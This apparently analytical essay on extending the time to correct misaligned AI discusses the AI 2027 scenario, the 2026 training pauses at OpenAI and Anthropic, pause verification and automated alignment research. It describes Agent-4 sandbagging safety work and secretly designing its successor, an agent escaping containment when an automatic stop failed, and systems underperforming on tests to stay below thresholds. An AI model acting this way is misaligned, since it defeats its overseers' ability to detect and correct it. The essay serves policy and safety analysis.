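Above all, participants wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Some measures made sense either way, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure.

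Invented scores show why such measures are valuable before anyone has identified the attacker.

| Response | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | +10 | −20 |
| Lock down networks with China | −15 | +10 |
| Isolate data centres and strengthen defences | +3 | +4 |

With these scores, cooperating with China is the best choice only when officials are more than 75% sure that a rogue AI is responsible, and mobilising is best only when they are less than about 23% sure. In between, their best choice is to isolate data centres and keep investigating.

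Participants in all four exercises also questioned whether the government could shut down the kinds of machines under attack on a wide scale, and asked whether it could shut down only the riskiest ones. To do that, it would need to know which systems were in use and have arrangements with the companies that ran them. Many thought that existing capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. They wanted a plan prepared in advance, backup communications and a team able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly. Most people with the skills for such a team work at AI companies, so the government might have to ask for help from the developer whose system it was trying to stop.

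The exercises are good evidence of what officials would want to know, but they do not reliably show how long officials would take to find out. The organisers revealed the culprit after a fictional week. When Hugging Face was attacked in real life, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to OpenAI's own agents, even though the company had the agents' records. Participants also knew they were in an exercise about AI, which probably made them suspect AI sooner.

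### When the decision crosses borders

A US order cannot shut down a data centre in China, so the two governments would have to act together or leave copies of the system running. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee released the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework treats loss of human control as a risk of advanced AI and calls for emergency measures, including plans and drills for AI incidents. It is guidance, so it does not give any official a new power to order a shutdown.

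On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The channel gives no one the power to order a shutdown, but it could shorten the time needed to identify an attacker. An American official could ask within the hour whether an attack came from China. A denial would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Network records showing the same agents attacking Chinese power stations would be much better evidence that China was not responsible, but China would have to be willing to reveal which of its power stations were vulnerable.

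## Can the time for correction be made longer?

If people cannot respond any faster, they might still regain control by extending the time available for correction. After a warning, a developer can slow development so that it does not produce a stronger system while staff look for the fault. It can also use AI systems to speed up repairs, though this shortens the response rather than extending the time available. Slowing development does not by itself restrain a system already in use. If the system in the opening example were renting computers, it could keep renting more while its successor's training was paused.

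### Two responses to the same warning

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that splits into two endings after an American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its AI system is misaligned. OpenBrain relies on the system, Agent-4, for most of its research. In September 2027, a weaker model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to continue in the other.

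| Date | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The company restricts Agent-4, investigates it and shuts it down | The company makes quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | It has a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and the government gives it its American rivals' computers | It deploys Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's aims |
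| December 2027 | The Chinese rival has caught up, and the two countries fail to agree on a slowdown | People probably have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| January 2028 | It has a model with the intended goals | Agent-5 continues to gain influence over the government |

In the slowdown ending, the company restricts Agent-4 before it has proof. It locks the shared memory through which half a million copies communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies saved in different weeks. The copies contradict one another on details, which reveals that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how to read a model's internal workings. The company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models only after learning this.

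Staff use these to build Safer-1, which reasons in English. It makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. Staff try different training methods on it and read its reasoning to find out which goals each method produces. This leads to Safer-2, the model with the intended goals.

At the start of *AI 2027*'s race ending, the company changes the written rules for its AI system, Agent-4, and does some retraining. The warning signs disappear and Agent-4 behaves more cautiously, but the fault remains. The company has about three months to correct it, from the first signs in September to December. In the other ending, the company needs about four months to get from those signs to a trustworthy replacement. It has the extra time only because it contained Agent-4 in October.

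The slowdown works only if several things go right. Someone has to catch the system, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would. Agent-4 has to accept the loss of its shared memory without resisting or escaping. Safer-1's written reasoning has to reflect its real plans, and researchers have to find a better training method within about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions optimistic and do not recommend either ending as a plan. The scenario shows which steps a slowdown would have to include, but it is not evidence that they would succeed.

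### A developer can spend only its lead

A developer that pauses alone can delay more dangerous systems only until its rivals catch up. After that, it can keep its own system switched off, but a rival has the most capable system.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not change this limit. If a developer is L months ahead and continues at a fraction f of its rivals' speed, the rivals catch up after L/(1 − f) months. The table shows three cases for a lead of four months.

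| Speed compared with rivals | Rivals catch up after | Progress the developer makes meanwhile | Progress it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 months | None | 4 months' worth |
| Half | 8 months | 4 months' worth | 4 months' worth |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 12 months' worth | 4 months' worth |

A gradual slowdown gives staff more calendar time, but the system they have to understand keeps changing. The developer gives up four months of progress in every case.

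The four-month figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, it estimated that openly available models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If every closed developer paused and open developers continued at the same pace, the pause would gain roughly four months. That is enough for two corrections, one after the other, in the earlier example where staff needed two months to correct each fault.

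The estimate does not measure how far the leading company is ahead of its closest rivals. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. These differences are well within the margin of error, so a company that paused alone in spring 2026 might have had almost no lead to use. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models, and a gap averaged over many benchmarks may not match the gap in any particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

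A past gap between the leader and its rivals also doesn't show how fast the rivals would catch up during a pause. Some of them may learn from the leader, for example by training on its models' answers, and would progress more slowly if the leader had nothing new for them to copy. Thieves could also end the lead overnight by stealing the leader's model weights.

In *AI 2027*, the government partly overcomes the limit. It effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and makes them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, which eventually restores its lead over China. But it also puts a few executives and officials in charge of an extremely powerful system, and some of them are tempted to use it to seize power.

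### What developers tried in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It moved safety work to secured computers first and left a significant number of other tasks paused. Its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

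The second pause, in September, was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. It began after the agent in a training run got online and the automatic stop failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company said it would resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards. It would not continue training the model involved, and planned a fresh run instead. Discarding a model is more expensive than waiting, but it avoids building on a system whose faults may be hard to remove.

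OpenAI must have resumed at least some of the paused work before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release does not show that every paused run had restarted, or that the fixes would work against a new kind of failure.

Anthropic's pause was partial. In a post on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also delayed new frontier models by six weeks, which went further because it held back the next generation.

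These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop profitable work when they find a fault. But they lasted weeks, and rivals did not have to stop at the same time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, because they believe they cannot safely slow the race alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes.

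Employees of AI companies had asked for something similar in July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted tools built with international coordination, and that companies wanted government-backed rules because these could apply to every company at once and be used to verify that a slowdown was happening. If a company only promises to slow down, its rivals have little reason to do the same, since they cannot check whether it has.

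On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The other two depend on rivals and governments, and coordination between competitors is also legally risky. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

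In the earlier example of four doublings in 7.5 months, an extra year spread across the releases would let staff act on all four warnings instead of two. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 2.5% if weaker systems revealed the whole danger, but only from 37% to 36% if they revealed a tenth of it. How much Amodei's proposal would help therefore depends on how much of the danger weaker systems reveal, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

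The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants a much longer delay. In July it proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox discuss, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. They spend a decade working cautiously on alignment and keep the process reversible. AI still changes society very quickly, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so the plan would not by itself prevent people from coming to depend on AI.

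### The case against slowing down

Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The skeptics on the committee in *AI 2027* explain why a government might take this position. They argue that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or quickly negotiate a treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. If the evidence against the system turned out to be a false alarm, the country would have given up its lead for nothing.

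This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause when the evidence is weak. It is less persuasive once people have strong evidence that the leading system is misaligned, because staying ahead then means being first to deploy a system nobody can direct. In the race ending, America keeps its lead but its government loses control to the AI. China may also have reasons to slow down. In that ending, it offers major concessions for a pause, but the American president rejects the offer because his country is winning.

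Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. A company that finds a problem in its own model can stop without making everyone else stop. But this relies on each company finding its own faults and choosing to act on them, even when a rival does not. Staff may also continue to use a model internally while its release is delayed.

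Another objection is that a pause lets hardware accumulate. If companies stop training but keep building data centres, they can use all the new chips at once when the pause ends. By the estimates used earlier, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and training uses at least four times as much computing power, so the effective computing power behind the best models grows roughly 12-fold or more each year.

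Suppose developers stop training and algorithm research for a year while data center construction continues. Their first training run after the pause can use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. They lack only the threefold efficiency gain that a year of algorithm research would have brought. Making that up takes about 5.3 months at the normal pace, so the year-long pause delays progress by less than half a year. If algorithm research had continued on small models, the delay could have been close to zero.

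The jump may do more harm than the lost delay, because a single release brings most of the year's progress without the warning signs that might have appeared in intermediate models. Developers could avoid this by increasing the size of training runs gradually after a pause, and governments could limit the construction of new data centres as well as training. Both measures would have to last longer than the pause. The objection applies less to the weeks-long pauses of 2026, because little hardware accumulates in two weeks.

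The benefit of a joint pause also depends on verification. *AI 2027* considers having inspectors confirm that both countries have switched off their AI chips. A full shutdown is simple to check but very expensive, and each side would still suspect the other of hiding some computers. A hidden cluster with 5% of the original computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the original speed, making about five weeks' worth of progress in a two-year pause. That advantage is tolerable at first, but it grows if one side keeps adding hidden chips.

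The alternative is to enclose chips in tamper-resistant boxes that report or restrict what the chips do. Companies could then keep running safer models, and a small secret project would find it harder to compete with them. The two countries would have to design the boxes together and let inspectors check them regularly. In the scenario, engineers think the scheme could work, but neither government trusts it enough to concede first.

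### Could AI systems do the safety work?

A pause is more useful if safety research speeds up during it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models that help build their successors could also help align them. In August, Anthropic reported a larger test of this idea. Claude agents had to find ways of retraining other models to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). The agents proposed a method, tested it and used the results to improve it.

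The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect score each method closed. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise its score to 94 and the human method to 68.

Claude found methods that improved the scores for all ten faults without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on safety tests that the agents had not seen, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models more than four times larger than those the agents had worked on. This matters because developers would want to try a repair on a small model before using it on a dangerous one.

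These results are strong for faults that researchers already know how to measure, but they are weaker evidence about a system that hides its aims. A method could raise such a system's score on a deception test by making it either honest or better at recognising tests. Unseen tests reduce this danger, but the system might recognise those too. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the quick fixes also make the measurements look better.

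As with the corrupted successors, the company would be relying on one suspect system to repair another. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it and does the rest well, so its overall record looks good. According to the scenario's notes, people got into trouble partly by trusting an earlier model's safety research too much.

Suppose AI systems could do safety research ten times as fast as people. A four-month pause would then produce 40 months' worth of work. But if a tenth of the original work is checks that people have to do, the overall speed-up is only about 5.3 times, and the pause produces about 21 months' worth. Skipping the checks would almost double the output, but the company would no longer know whether to trust the results.

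In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the developer tries to keep the checks manageable by choosing a slower AI researcher that people can understand. Safer-1 does not have to be trustworthy, because staff can read its reasoning. Safer-2 has the intended goals and helps oversee Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer follow directly. Each model then oversees the next. Even if every handover had a 95% chance of preserving the intended goals, there would be only about a 60% chance of preserving them through ten handovers.

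AI systems can also speed up the work that creates the danger. If they made safety research ten times as fast but capability research twenty times as fast, safety researchers would get half as much done before each advance in capabilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement would probably favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it. A developer can shift the balance by giving its safety researchers AI systems and computers while holding back work on more capable models. Faster safety research is therefore more useful during a slowdown in capability research than as a replacement for one.

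### Limits on self-improvement

Ord also lists possible restrictions on self-improvement itself, including limits on how much capability may increase each month, enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on particular methods. He does not work out the details.

The earlier example of accelerating growth shows how the first two would differ. Without limits, four doublings take 7.5 months. The table shows the effect of adding a cap of 10% growth a month, a three-month stop after each of the first three doublings, or both.

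| Rule | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|
| No limit | 7.5 months |
| Enforced stops | 16.5 months |
| Monthly cap | 29 months |
| Both | 38 months |

A cap prevents growth from accelerating, so people get about seven months for each doubling. Stops let the system improve quickly between levels, but give staff time to study one version before anyone trains the next. Stops could also be conditional, with work resuming only when the developer has shown that its monitoring and shutdown controls work on the current system. A fixed three-month stop would be too short if a fault took six months to understand.

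Either rule has to cover a company's internal systems. If a monthly cap applied only to released models, a developer that released one model a year could make a 3.1-fold jump while staying within the average. It might also have used a much stronger system internally throughout the year. If only one company or country accepted the limits, its rivals would continue at full speed, so the lead-time limit would apply again.

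Capability is difficult to measure precisely enough to enforce a limit. On Epoch's index, the range for GPT-5.5's score spans about ten points, from 155.4 to 165.8, while the average gap between open and closed models is eight points over four months. A regulator using this index might need several months to tell whether a developer had exceeded a monthly cap. Enforced stops need less frequent measurements, but a system could stay below a threshold by deliberately doing badly on the test.

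A minimum generation time might be easier to enforce. If governments required six months between the start of one major training run and the start of the next, inspectors could check dates and computer use without having to agree on how intelligent each model was. Developers could still make large gains in a single run or improve a model's tools between runs, so the rule would work best with stops based on what the system can do.
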